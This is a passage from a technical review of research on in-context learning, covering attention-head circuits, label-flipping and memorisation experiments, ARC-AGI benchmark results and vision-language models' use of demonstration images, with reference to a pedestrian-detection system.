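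Patching the label tokens at every layer exactly reproduced the effect of swapping the labels. A reviewer pointed out that this would happen in any transformer, even an untrained one, so only the partial patches provide evidence about how the model uses its examples.

The researchers also tested whether the heads they had identified were enough alone. They kept 79 heads active at the last arrow and replaced the output of the others there. The model retained about 60% of its margin, but with a random set of similar size it retained none. With 189 heads it did better than the intact model, apparently because many of the replaced heads normally reduce the margin. The test covers only how the model reads the labels, not the earlier steps, because the rest of the prompt ran normally. The result also depends on what replaces the missing outputs. When the researchers used averages from ordinary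 text, the identified heads did no better than random ones.

### How far the circuit account reaches

Two other models, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, had the same main parts, though not always in the same form. When no label repeated, Llama still gave a label on 67% of prompts, compared with 10% for Qwen. Adding the gate signal had the predicted effect in all three models, but removing the heads that detect repeats changed the answers as predicted only in Qwen. Even in Qwen, about half of the gate signal comes from a source that Gao and Gao couldn't identify.

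The attention formula doesn't extend to longer prompts. Gao and Gao fitted it to prompts with twelve demonstrations, and with eighteen it overestimated the attention to matching labels for more than 90% of heads. Each head seems to have a roughly fixed amount of attention for matching labels, so extra demonstrations divide it further. That might be one reason why many-shot prompts bring diminishing returns, although they use hundreds of demonstrations, far more than eighteen.

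Gao and Gao tested base models, mainly of three to four billion parameters, on short sentences, with two classes in most tests and up to twelve demonstrations. They found the same parts in related models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and in one instruction-tuned model. GPT-3 is more than twenty times larger than the biggest of these. Their account also doesn't cover how models follow instructions or write long answers. For arbitrary sentence labels, though, the evidence for a lookup is strong, and Gao and Gao found no step that resembles fitting a rule to the examples.

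A lookup can only use distinctions that the model already represents. The models never learned to label words by their third letter or by whether they had an even number of letters, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. Gao and Gao found no simple internal representation of these properties. When they wrote the missing class into the network by hand on one such task, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. This resembles the Bayesian task with zero prior, since a prompt can apparently assign new labels only to categories the model already represents.

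### Separate machinery for recognition and learning

In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) use "task recognition" and "task learning" more narrowly than usual. Task recognition is working out which labels are possible, and task learning is working out which label belongs to which text. Even an ordinary sentiment test involves both. The researchers searched for the attention heads responsible in models of 3 to 34 billion parameters, using seven datasets and eight demonstrations per prompt.

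Ablating the top 3% of heads for finding the possible labels cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Ablating the top 3% for choosing among the labels lowered accuracy by about 30%, but most answers were still valid labels. Yang and colleagues also scrambled the letters in the demonstration texts, so that there was no mapping left to learn. Ablating the heads for choosing among labels then made hardly any difference, while ablating the heads for finding them still greatly impaired performance.

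According to Yang and colleagues, induction heads and task vectors mostly help the model find the possible labels. This fits the LAMBADA result, where demonstrations mainly showed GPT-3 what kind of answer to give. It is harder to reconcile with Gao and Gao's readers, which work like induction heads but also pick the right label. The two teams may be describing different heads, since they used different selection criteria and a head that copies repeated tokens does not necessarily match classes of sentences.

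*Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) similarly distinguishes the type of task (a name goes with a sport) from the specific pairing (Tim goes with basketball). In patching experiments on models of up to 13 billion parameters, the type of task transferred in 100% of trials and the specific pairing in 62%. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the two tests differed. The test for task type replaced the output of a single MLP and measured a shift in probability towards words of the right category, such as foods. The test for specific pairings replaced a token's whole vector and required the exact answer.

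The difference between how models handle familiar and new tasks is clearest in much simpler networks. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain is in effect a task. With few chains in the training data, the network memorised them all and used the prompt to identify which one had produced the sequence. With many chains, it developed a different circuit, with an induction head that estimated the probabilities from the prompt. This method also worked on chains that were not in the training data.

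For intermediate numbers of chains, the network first learned the general method, but memorisation replaced it as training continued. Its loss on the training chains kept falling, so only a test on unseen chains would have revealed the change. Gibson and colleagues used ten-state sequences, so their thresholds can't be assumed to hold for large language models. But their result shows that either mechanism can produce good in-context predictions.

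### Reliability of the answers

Because the model draws its answer from the prompt, small changes to the demonstrations can reverse that answer. In Gao and Gao's experiments, reordering twelve demonstrations left the average margin unchanged but shifted the margin by more than one nat on half of the prompts. That shift is larger than the average margin, so it can easily turn a right answer into a wrong one. The brakes offset the bias towards recent labels on average, but not necessarily on any particular prompt. Kim likewise blames a bias towards recent examples for 72.7% of the failures to reproduce a specific pairing.

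A wrong label also does damage. The 2.87-nat drop in the table came from a single demonstration whose sentence no longer matched its label. The writers store each pairing as given, and the gate responds to a repeated label whether or not it is correct. Labels with their own meaning bias the answer towards that meaning. This bias comes from pretraining, varies in strength with model size, and can also be wrong.

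A model can also answer confidently when it has identified the wrong task. In the Bayesian formula, the weights of the candidate tasks always add up to one, so if the right task isn't among them, the least bad candidate can still get nearly all the weight. Neither the formula nor the circuit compares the answer with a source outside the prompt and the model's training.

An engineer who used labelled camera images as few-shot examples in a perception function could at least fix the examples and their order and test that exact prompt. The prompt would then be part of the system being assessed, and replacing an image would require new tests, much as retraining the network would.

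## Whether few-shot success shows general learning

A language model can get a good few-shot score in three ways. In recall, its pretraining data included the test question or a very similar one, and the model reproduces the answer from memory. In recognition, the data included the task but not that question, so the demonstrations only have to indicate which task to do. In learning, the model uses the demonstrations to work out a mapping from inputs to answers that it didn't have before. Only learning would justify the hope that a few examples can prepare a large model for a situation its developers didn't foresee.

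The score alone is consistent with all three, but they lead to different predictions when an experimenter changes the demonstrations or the test items. In the table, accuracy means agreement with the original, correct answers.

| Change | Accuracy under recall | Under recognition | Under learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions for a familiar task | Falls | Holds | Holds |
| Random labels in the demonstrations | Holds | Holds | Falls to chance |
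| Flipped labels in the demonstrations | Holds | Holds | Falls below chance |
| Labels without meaning, such as "foo" | Falls to chance | Falls to chance | Holds |
| A task unlike anything in pretraining | Falls | Falls | Holds |

Recognizing a known task and learning a new one are hard to separate, because on Xie and colleagues' Bayesian account even using arbitrary labels can count as selecting a task the model already knows. So it also matters how much a task can differ from the model's pretraining tasks before the model fails at it.

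### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran the random-label test on six language models, from 774 million parameters to GPT-3. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets (only six for the two largest models) and put 16 demonstrations in each prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones from the same set lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Prompts with random labels still generally scored higher than prompts without demonstrations.

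Other properties of the demonstrations mattered more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from an unrelated source lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. When the model had to predict the label from the text, replacing the real labels with random English words lowered performance by 5 to 16 points. Demonstrations that no longer paired a text with a label were about as good as none, or worse. Using more than eight demonstrations hardly helped, as expected if the model is recognising the task, since a handful is enough to show the topic, the possible answers and the format.

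Min and colleagues conclude that these models did not learn new tasks from the prompt, if learning means picking up which labels go with which inputs. In a broader sense they did learn, because they adapted to the kind of text and the set of answers and became more accurate.

The experiment shows that the models didn't need the correct pairings of inputs and labels, but it doesn't show that they couldn't use them. Labels such as "positive" have a meaning of their own that a model can rely on instead. Several models were also barely better than guessing on many of the classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels couldn't lower their accuracy much. Some losses were larger than the averages suggest. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial news sentences.

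### Flipped and meaningless labels

Flipped labels are a harder test because the demonstrations then contradict what the words mean. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, applied it to models from OpenAI and Google on six two-class datasets, with 16 demonstrations per class. If a model has accuracy $a$ with correct labels and follows the flipped ones on a share $w$ of the test items, its accuracy becomes

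$$A_{\text{flipped}} = w(1-a) + (1-w)\,a$$

The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which corresponds to following the flipped labels on about 84% of items. Small models hardly changed their answers. The accuracy of GPT-3 models, including the 175-billion-parameter one, fell only to about 50%.

That is a poor result for an ideal Bayesian predictor. In the earlier film-review calculation, two flipped demonstrations were enough to reverse the answer, and these prompts contained 32. Either GPT-3 gave the flipped task almost no weight to begin with, or it doesn't combine evidence according to the formula.

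Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost much more. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM scored at chance with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters but well above chance with 540 billion. The PaLM models had the same training data and procedure, so this comparison isolates the effect of the number of parameters. The researchers used only 100 test items per dataset, enough to detect differences this large but not small ones.

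These models date from 2022 or earlier, and the size at which the ability appears varies. On easier tasks such as sentiment, some small models do better than chance even when the labels are meaningless. Gao and Gao traced the label lookup in a 4-billion-parameter model, which also handled arbitrary labels well.

Instruction tuning, which follows pretraining, made models better at using demonstrations when the labels had no meaning, but worse when the demonstrations conflicted with a meaning the labels already had. It raised the smallest PaLM model's accuracy with meaningless labels by 9.6 points. With flipped labels, no instruction-tuned version scored below chance, while the untuned models went as low as 31%. An engineer who wanted to redefine a familiar word by example, such as making "obstacle" exclude plastic bags, would face this kind of conflict.

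### Demonstrations that bring memorised text to the surface

Neither label test rules out recall, and demonstrations can make recall more likely. In *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the first part of an item from a public dataset, such as "How many cubic feet of space does a", and checked whether it produced the rest, "gallon of water occupy?". The prompt also contained 0, 25, 50, 100 or 200 other complete, labelled items from the same dataset. The researchers counted exact and nearly exact continuations as memorised.

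Without demonstrations, GPT-4 reproduced between 11% and 16.5% of the items, depending on the dataset. It reproduced 18% to 63.5% with 25 or 50 demonstrations, and 24% to 75% with 100 or 200. The labels contributed little, and seeing some items from a dataset was enough to make the model reproduce others. A gain from demonstrations is therefore not in itself evidence against recall.

It is less clear whether GPT-4 used these memories to answer the test questions. On three of the four datasets, memorisation and accuracy rose together across the five prompt lengths, with correlations between 0.88 and 1.00. But both tend to rise as prompts get longer, and a high correlation is easy to get with only five points. On the fourth dataset, RTE, the correlation was −0.30. Stronger evidence is that GPT-4 was more accurate on memorised items than on the others in nearly every setting, although memorised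 items may simply be easier. OpenAI couldn't exclude that possibility either when it checked GPT-3 for contamination. Golchin and colleagues chose datasets that were in the model's training data, so their percentages don't indicate how common the problem is elsewhere.

### Patterns made of random tokens

In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) ruled out recall by building prompts from random tokens, in sequences unlikely to appear on any web page. They tested Pythia, a family of ten models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and some of Meta's Llama models.

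In the simplest task, the prompt contained a random sequence, some filler, and then the same sequence without its last token. Every Pythia model with at least 410 million parameters supplied the missing token at least 93% of the time. Recall from training can't explain this result, because the sequence was random. Accuracy dropped when the researchers inserted different filler into the sequence each time it appeared. With ten filler tokens inside a ten-token sequence, the largest Pythia model's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 70.7%.

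Another task required the model to infer which position in a list to copy, as in this prompt:

```
lamp river seven coat -> river
paper green dog mile -> green
salt tower nine glass ->
```

The answer is "tower", and picking one of the four words at random would be right 25% of the time. The largest Pythia model reached 77.8% when the rule was to take the first word and 90.1% for the last word, but only 22.4% for the second and 29.7% for the third. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters did somewhat better on the second and third words, at 40.0% and 33.8%. These models copied reliably from either end of the list but were near chance in between, so their ability to learn from demonstrations did not extend even to all versions of one very simple rule.

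Accuracy at plain copying also depended on how common the tokens were. Rarer tokens tend to have higher numbers in the model's vocabulary, because the software that builds the vocabulary adds common pieces first. For the largest Pythia model, the correlation between token number and accuracy was −0.76. Further training narrowed the accuracy gap between common and rare tokens but did not close it.

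Niu and colleagues take this as evidence against Olsson and colleagues' description of induction heads as copying patterns regardless of which tokens they contain. That may go too far. A network could have a general copying rule and still fail on rare tokens because it had too little training to give them distinct vectors. Either way, the model handles a new pattern less well when its tokens were rare in pretraining.

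### Tasks outside the training range

Nobody can list every task in a web-scale training set, so researchers who want to know how far a model gets from its training tasks work with small networks and artificial ones. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, used linear functions. Each task is a list of ten hidden numbers $w$, and each demonstration pairs an input $x$ with

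$$y = w^{\top}x + \text{noise}$$

A small transformer had to predict the next $y$ from up to 50 such pairs. Every $w$ had length one, so each task was a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. The researchers trained the transformer only on tasks from a cap around one pole, then tested it on tasks from the whole sphere.

When the cap was narrower than about 120 degrees, measured from the pole to the edge, the network did well inside the cap and worse outside it. With wider caps, it did equally well everywhere, including at the opposite pole, where it had no training tasks. With noisy data, the change came at about 135 degrees. Outside the cap, many of these networks also beat the best possible Bayesian predictor for their training tasks. That predictor can never select a task outside the cap because it gives every such task a prior of zero, a restriction that evidently doesn't apply to a trained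 network.

The result is less dramatic than it sounds, because in ten dimensions most of a sphere's surface lies near the equator. A cap of 120 degrees therefore covers about 94% of the surface, and one of 135 degrees covers more than 99%. Networks generalised fully only when training left out no more than a few per cent of the tasks, although the missing tasks could be up to 60 degrees from anything in training. But networks trained on a cap of only 45 degrees, less than 1% of the surface, showed some ability outside it.

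The number of distinct training tasks mattered as well as their spread. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks on between 4 and 2,048 tasks each. Networks trained on few tasks fitted those tasks but failed on new ones, even inside the cap. Networks trained on many tasks succeeded only inside the cap if it was narrow, but everywhere if it was wide. Specialisation also had a benefit, as networks trained on a narrow cap beat ordinary least squares, the standard general method, on tasks inside the cap when given only a few demonstrations.

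Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, derive a related trade-off mathematically. Training data with more extreme tasks make it easier to identify the right task when the test tasks have shifted, but worsen generalisation when training data is scarce. Azizian and Hasan cite the sphere experiment and two others as evidence that in-context learning has only a limited ability to extrapolate to new kinds of task.

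### Artificial grammars

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, studied a similar question using 18 existing language models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. They invented grammars that generate strings of symbols. One rule, for instance, replaces a placeholder with either "3 1" or "1 2 3". They gave each model example strings without instructions, either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data.

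The researchers then tested whether the model found a new correct string $s$ more probable than a string $s'$ that was one edit away from being correct. Their measure is equivalent to

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(p(s) > p(s')\big)$$

for a randomly chosen pair, where ties count half and 0.5 is the result of guessing.

After fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, the average ranged from 0.59 for the Llama 3 family to 0.78 for Qwen. More parameters helped in-context learning in some families, including Qwen, Pythia and Llama 2, but the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model beat the 12-billion-parameter one, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was one of the two worst of all 18 models. Family and training made at least as much difference as size in this range. In-context learning was worst on strings of tokens that had barely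 occurred in pretraining, and fine-tuning worked much better on them, which matches the Pythia result on rare tokens.

Ghosh and colleagues next changed between one and five rules of the grammar and tested the models on the changed languages without new examples. Fine-tuning and in-context learning did about equally well, and both succeeded only on the language with one changed rule. This is weaker evidence against general learning than it may seem, because even a perfect learner of the original grammar would have no way to know the changed rules. The models had learned one language, and that knowledge helped only to the extent that the next language shared its rules. The team didn't test instruction-tuned models or models above 13 billion parameters, and it expects in-context learning to improve with size.

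### ARC-AGI

Much larger systems have since done well on ARC-AGI, a few-shot test of coloured-grid puzzles whose designers meant to make recall and recognition useless. According to Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, each task gives a few pairs of grids, usually about three, in which some rule turns the input grid into the output. The solver has to infer the rule and gets two attempts to draw the output for a new input. Grids are at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten values. People wrote every task around a different rule, using only ideas that young children have, such as objects, simple shapes and small numbers. The tasks used for official scoring are not public.

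At least two members of the public with no special training solved each task in ARC-AGI-2, the harder version from 2025. The benchmark's creators reported in May 2025 that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 3.0%. The best entry in that year's open competition reached 24%. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *GPT-5.6 Series* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%. The competition used a different set of hidden tasks from the one for commercial systems, so the 24% is not strictly comparable, but the rise is far too large for this difference to explain.

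These recent scores don't measure what GPT-3's did. On a multiple-choice question, GPT-3 only had to process the prompt and each option once. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and each token of that working takes another run of the network. In its working, the model can propose a rule, try it on the demonstrations, and start again if it doesn't fit. On one task from the original ARC-AGI, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning and its Deep Think version used 138,000.

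Software around the model can add more such cycles. The company Poetiq built a program that made Gemini 3 Pro refine its solutions repeatedly, which raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. The weights didn't change, so the extra 23 points came from the procedure. The 92.5% was also achieved by a whole system working at length, so it is weak evidence of what a network can infer from three examples in one pass.

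### What the ARC-AGI scores establish

A score above 90% on hidden tasks, each with its own rule, is hard to explain as recall of individual answers. The tasks could have leaked, because testing a commercial system means sending them to the company's servers. But the simplest explanation is that the system found most of the rules from the demonstrations. That is learning in the strict sense, which Min and colleagues' models failed to show, and it covers a much wider range of rules than any controlled experiment on smaller models.

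Familiarity with the type of puzzle may still have helped. Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning on one task referred to the value 3 as green, its colour in ARC-AGI, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor colours. Chollet and colleagues infer that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. They think a model can now overfit to a benchmark without seeing its hidden tasks, if the public tasks are similar enough, but they can't say how much this raises scores.

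They also argued in January 2026 that AI reasoning remained tied to the knowledge in a model's training data. ARC-AGI-3 was to be the next test of that claim. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions or demonstrations, so the player has to work out the goal and rules by exploring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In some failures, the models seemed to mistake an unfamiliar game for one they knew from training. In others, a model completed a level without understanding the game, and then couldn't apply what had worked.

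Scores later rose. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 with ARC Prize's standard test software, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own method of managing long contexts. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and it wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules. Anyone arguing that such systems can't cope with unfamiliar rules would have to explain this result.

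The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% also shows how much scores depend on the set-up. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the standard software deleted the oldest messages, including the model's earlier observations. Condensing old material instead of deleting it was one of the two changes that raised the score. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepts general settings that are available to every customer, but not software that was built for the test or contains knowledge of its format, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports.

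A high score also doesn't require a large, general model, at least on the first version of the benchmark. A network with 7 million parameters, slightly fewer than SMIRK's pedestrian detector, reached 45% on the original ARC-AGI, though only 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Another, with 76,000 parameters and no pretraining, reached 20% and 4% after training from scratch on each puzzle. Narrow methods can therefore solve some of the original puzzles, so the case for generality depends mainly on results from the harder versions and on the same commercial models' ability to do many other things.

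### What grid puzzles leave out

These puzzles require little perception, because a language model typically receives the grid as rows of integers that give the exact value of each cell. Camera images are ambiguous, and most of a pedestrian detector's task is deciding things like whether a dark shape at the roadside is a person or a bin.

The puzzles' makers also checked that people could solve each one, so every puzzle has a rule that can be found from its demonstrations. A system can assume this without losing points, and it gains none for recognising that no known rule applies. On the road, however, three pictures of a new type of vehicle may fit several rules that give different answers for the next picture.

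Reasoning at length works well on ARC-AGI partly because the system can test candidate rules against the demonstrations and discard any that fail to reproduce a known output before it answers. But a new camera frame comes with no correct answer to check against. There is also little time to reason, since SMIRK processes ten images a second and even a 96-token reasoning trace requires 96 successive runs of a large network.

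Finally, ARC-AGI counts all wrong answers equally and doesn't penalize a second attempt. At 92.5%, the system still fails about one puzzle in thirteen, and the score doesn't show which puzzles it fails or whether the system had any sign that its answers were wrong.

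## How far vision-language models use the image

The grid puzzles in ARC-AGI reach a language model as exact integers, but a photograph first has to go through another network, the image encoder. The encoder divides the picture into small squares, called patches, and computes a vector for each. Another component converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for its own tokens, and the software inserts them into the prompt among the words. Attention heads can then copy information from these image tokens to later words, as they do between words.

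Developers often start with an image encoder such as OpenAI's CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and a language model already pretrained on text, then train the two together. An encoder that divides pictures into patches 32 pixels wide turns a 512-by-512-pixel picture into 256 image tokens, and a distant pedestrian may cover only two or three of them.

This design doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on the image. Training still lowers the next-token loss, and if the wording of a question is enough to predict the answer, the model can lower the loss without using the image tokens. The answer to "Should the driver slow down in this fog?" is almost always yes, so a model that relies on its language prior would get it right even with a blank image.

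### Rules that only the pictures show

In a few-shot prompt with images, each demonstration pairs a picture with an answer:

```
[picture with the numbers 3 and 5] -> 15
[picture with the numbers 2 and 4] -> 8
[picture with the numbers 6 and 3] ->
```

The answer is 18. The text contains only "15" and "8", so the model has to read the numbers in the pictures and compare them with the answers to find that the rule is multiplication. If the prompt also included the question "What is the product of the two numbers?", the model wouldn't need the demonstrations, so a right answer wouldn't be evidence that it had learned from them.

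In *Watch and Learn*, Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, and varied how much of the task it could get from text. One task was operator induction, which resembles the example above, and the other was Clock, which uses pictures of clocks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over prompts with one, two and four demonstrations.

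| Form of the prompt | Clock | Operator induction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in place of the pictures | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Pictures, which the model first describes in words | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Pictures, with an instruction about the task | 70.4 | 86.1 | 78.3 |
| Pictures, with a general instruction | 12.8 | 76.7 | 44.8 |

The model got nearly everything right after describing the pictures in words, so it could evidently read them. It could also infer a rule from text demonstrations. It had trouble only when inferring the rule directly from the pictures, and much more trouble without a hint such as "What is the mathematical result of the blue number and the red number?" Shabtay and colleagues conclude that the model relies on the text and underuses the demonstration images.

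The fall from 78.3% to 44.8% exaggerates the general problem, because most of it comes from Clock. Over a wider set of 11 tasks, replacing the specific instructions with a general instruction lowered the same model's average only from 69.8% to 62.3%. On a task about shapes, accuracy rose from 81.0% to 95.8%.

The model also learned something from the pictures. On five tasks with the general instruction, it scored 66.6% with four demonstrations and about 32% with none. Shuffling the answers among the pictures lowered the score to about 36%, so nearly all of the gain depended on the correct pairings. The language models that Min and colleagues tested in 2022 hardly needed correct pairings, though the labels in those tests already had meanings.

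### Practice with hidden rules

Shabtay and colleagues suspected that the model had too little practice. Ordinary text contains many passages where several examples follow the same pattern, but training data probably contain few series of pictures with an unstated rule. They built MIME, a training set of 23,578 small puzzles, each with one to five demonstrations and a final picture. The rules involve the sides of polygons, properties of abstract shapes, changes to coloured grids, arithmetic on the corners of triangles, or objects in simple computer-generated scenes. All the puzzles have the same general instruction, which doesn't mention the rule.

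Fine-tuning on MIME raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average over the 11 tasks from 62.3% to 77.4%. Two other models, with 8 and 4 billion parameters, gained 8.1 and 18.0 points. Two earlier methods that shift a model's attention towards the demonstration images left Qwen3-VL-8B at 62.3%.

A variant of the training hides each demonstration's answer half of the time, so that the model can use only the picture. Qwen3-VL-8B had the same average accuracy with this variant, but it attended more consistently to the demonstration images, and its accuracy depended less on the prompt's format.

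The researchers tested whether hiding the rule mattered by training the model on the same puzzles with the rule written in the prompt. With four demonstrations, this version gained 12.3 points over the untrained model on five tasks, compared with 22.0 points when the rule was hidden. Hiding the rule therefore accounts for a little under half of the gain. Training on only the final pictures, with the rule in words and no demonstrations, raised the average by just 2.5 points, so most of the remaining gain seems to come from practice with demonstrations.

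It is less certain that the model acquired a general skill. The test pictures looked very different from the training pictures, which makes memorisation unlikely. But leaving the triangle puzzles out of training lowered the score by 10.2 points, while leaving out any other type changed it by at most 2.6 points. Much of the benefit may come from practice at arithmetic with numbers in pictures, which operator induction also requires. On MARVEL, a separate set of abstract visual puzzles where guessing gets 25%, training raised accuracy only from 27.0% to 29.1%.

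The trained model also depends more on its demonstrations, so it follows both correct and wrong ones more closely. Replacing four correct demonstrations with ones that followed a different rule cut the untrained model's accuracy from 66.6% to about 16%, and the trained model's from 88.6% to 10%.

### An 8-billion-parameter model level with Claude Opus 5

The next table compares the trained model with much larger ones on the five tasks. The column for the other four tasks shows an average calculated from the published scores.

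| Model | Parameters | Clock | Other four tasks | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8 billion | 12.8 | 70.5 | 59.0 |
| The same, trained on MIME | 8 billion | 62.8 | 79.6 | 76.2 |
| The same, with answers hidden half the time | 8 billion | 70.1 | 80.1 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 235 billion | 31.0 | 86.8 | 75.7 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 241 billion | 15.3 | 77.8 | 65.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not published | 43.3 | 76.4 | 69.8 |
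| Claude Opus 5 | not published | 36.1 | 86.1 | 76.1 |

The trained model's overall score matches that of Claude Opus 5, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, but only because of the Clock task. Claude Opus 5 is about 6 points ahead on the other four tasks. The trained model had also practised this type of puzzle, while the models it was compared with had not, as far as anyone outside their developers knows.

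Increasing Qwen3-VL from 8 to 235 billion parameters raised its overall score by 16.7 points, almost as much as the 17.2 points gained from training on MIME. But larger models don't always score higher, since InternVL3.5 is slightly larger than the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and scored 10 points lower. Scale also helped least on tasks that depended most on the images. On Clock, no large model reached 45%, while a small model trained on MIME scored above 60%.

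More demonstrations also narrowed the gap. With 16, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.6%, close to the trained model's score with four. The trained model scored 96.3% with 16.

### Pictures that contradict expectation

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for scale in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. They showed models pictures such as a peacock with three legs and asked how many legs the animal had. Models often answered "2", the usual number for a bird. Either the model can't count the legs, or it can but its expectation about peacocks overrides the count. The researchers reasoned that demonstrations could distinguish these explanations, because a few pictures of other animals with their correct leg counts don't teach a model to count but do indicate that the task is to count what is visible.

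Their account is a Bayesian average over ways of producing the answer, rather than over candidate tasks. To say how many legs a bird has, a model could recognise the bird and recall the usual number, or it could find the legs and count them. Both methods give the same answer on ordinary pictures, so only pictures with an unusual number of legs can show which one the model used. If demonstrations shift weight towards counting, accuracy should rise mainly on the unusual pictures, whereas it would rise about equally on both kinds if they only taught the answer format.

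The main test has 1,160 pictures for five tasks: counting legs, naming an animal's colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, and judging which way an object faces or how two objects are arranged. In 650 pictures, the usual answer is right. In the other 510, the researchers had an image generator change the relevant detail, for example by turning an octagonal stop sign into a diamond. They also had it redraw or generate the ordinary pictures, so that the generator's style wouldn't distinguish the altered ones. Two people checked each picture without knowing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded 426 of 936 altered candidates.

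With 16 demonstrations, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model gained 27.2 percentage points in accuracy on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. Smaller models gained less, and not consistently. The table shows the changes for altered pictures.

| Task | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion | 235 billion |
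|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | +11.0 | +8.6 | +32.6 | +29.4 |
| Colour | +0.3 | +6.7 | +15.3 | +18.9 |
| Shape of sign | +2.3 | +4.8 | +12.3 | +15.6 |
| Direction | +8.5 | −11.5 | +21.0 | +39.8 |
| Arrangement | +1.2 | −3.4 | +5.2 | +12.3 |

The exact sizes of the gains are uncertain because some of the published figures disagree. On colour, for example, the paper's appendix shows the 32-billion-parameter model going from 70.0% to 96.7% on altered pictures, a gain of 26.7 points, while another published figure puts the gain at 15.3. Both versions support the main result that the big models benefit much more.

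Four other model families with around 30 billion parameters also improved by 11.5 to 30.3 points over all the pictures when given demonstrations. Demonstrations made some small models much less accurate. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model's accuracy at counting circles in simple drawings fell from 95.0% without demonstrations to 23.3% with 16. Wang and colleagues suggest that the prompt was too long for the model, since 16 or 32 demonstrations with images can take more than 100,000 tokens.

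### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Several controls support the explanation that demonstrations redirect the model to the picture. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model's accuracy on counting was 54.4% with real images in the demonstrations, 32.1% without demonstrations, and 28.4% with blank images in the demonstrations. Shuffling the demonstrations' answers lowered the 235-billion-parameter model's accuracy on simple drawings from 81.1% to 57.5%, but the 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy stayed at about 63%. Jerry Wei and colleagues had found the same contrast in text, where flipped labels changed large models' answers but hardly affected small models.

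The researchers also tested the effect of blocking image tokens. They used a method that assigns approximate words to these tokens to find those that corresponded to "peacock" and those that corresponded to visible legs. With demonstrations, the model attended less to the "peacock" tokens and more to the leg tokens. Blocking the "peacock" tokens without any demonstrations raised counting accuracy from 32.1% to 46.3%, while blocking the same number of random tokens lowered it to 28.2%. On colour, blocking the "peacock" tokens helped more than 16 demonstrations did. The network therefore already contained the information needed for the right answer.

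On ordinary pictures, demonstrations lowered counting accuracy by 7.0 points at 32 billion parameters and 6.3 points at 235 billion. When the model relies less on its expectations, it loses the right answers they supplied, and its counting isn't reliable enough to replace them all. With these figures, demonstrations would raise overall accuracy only if unusual pictures made up more than about 18% of the total. Such pictures are far rarer on the road, but they may also be the most dangerous, so a developer would have to weigh errors on ordinary and unusual pictures separately, as SMIRK's developers did with missed pedestrians and ghost braking.

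Counting remained weak even with demonstrations. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model got 4.2% of the altered counting pictures right without demonstrations and 35.8% with 16. Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 went from 21.3% to 70.1%, so the choice of model mattered as much as the demonstrations. Letting models reason in writing before they answered did not consistently improve results.

Demonstrations didn't reliably improve accuracy on drawings of 8 to 16 shapes, where expectations about animals don't interfere, and they lowered it for 10 and 15 shapes. Wang and colleagues conclude that demonstrations can select an ability the model already has but don't create or repair one. Gao and Gao found a similar limit in text, where a prompt could assign new labels only to distinctions the model already represented.

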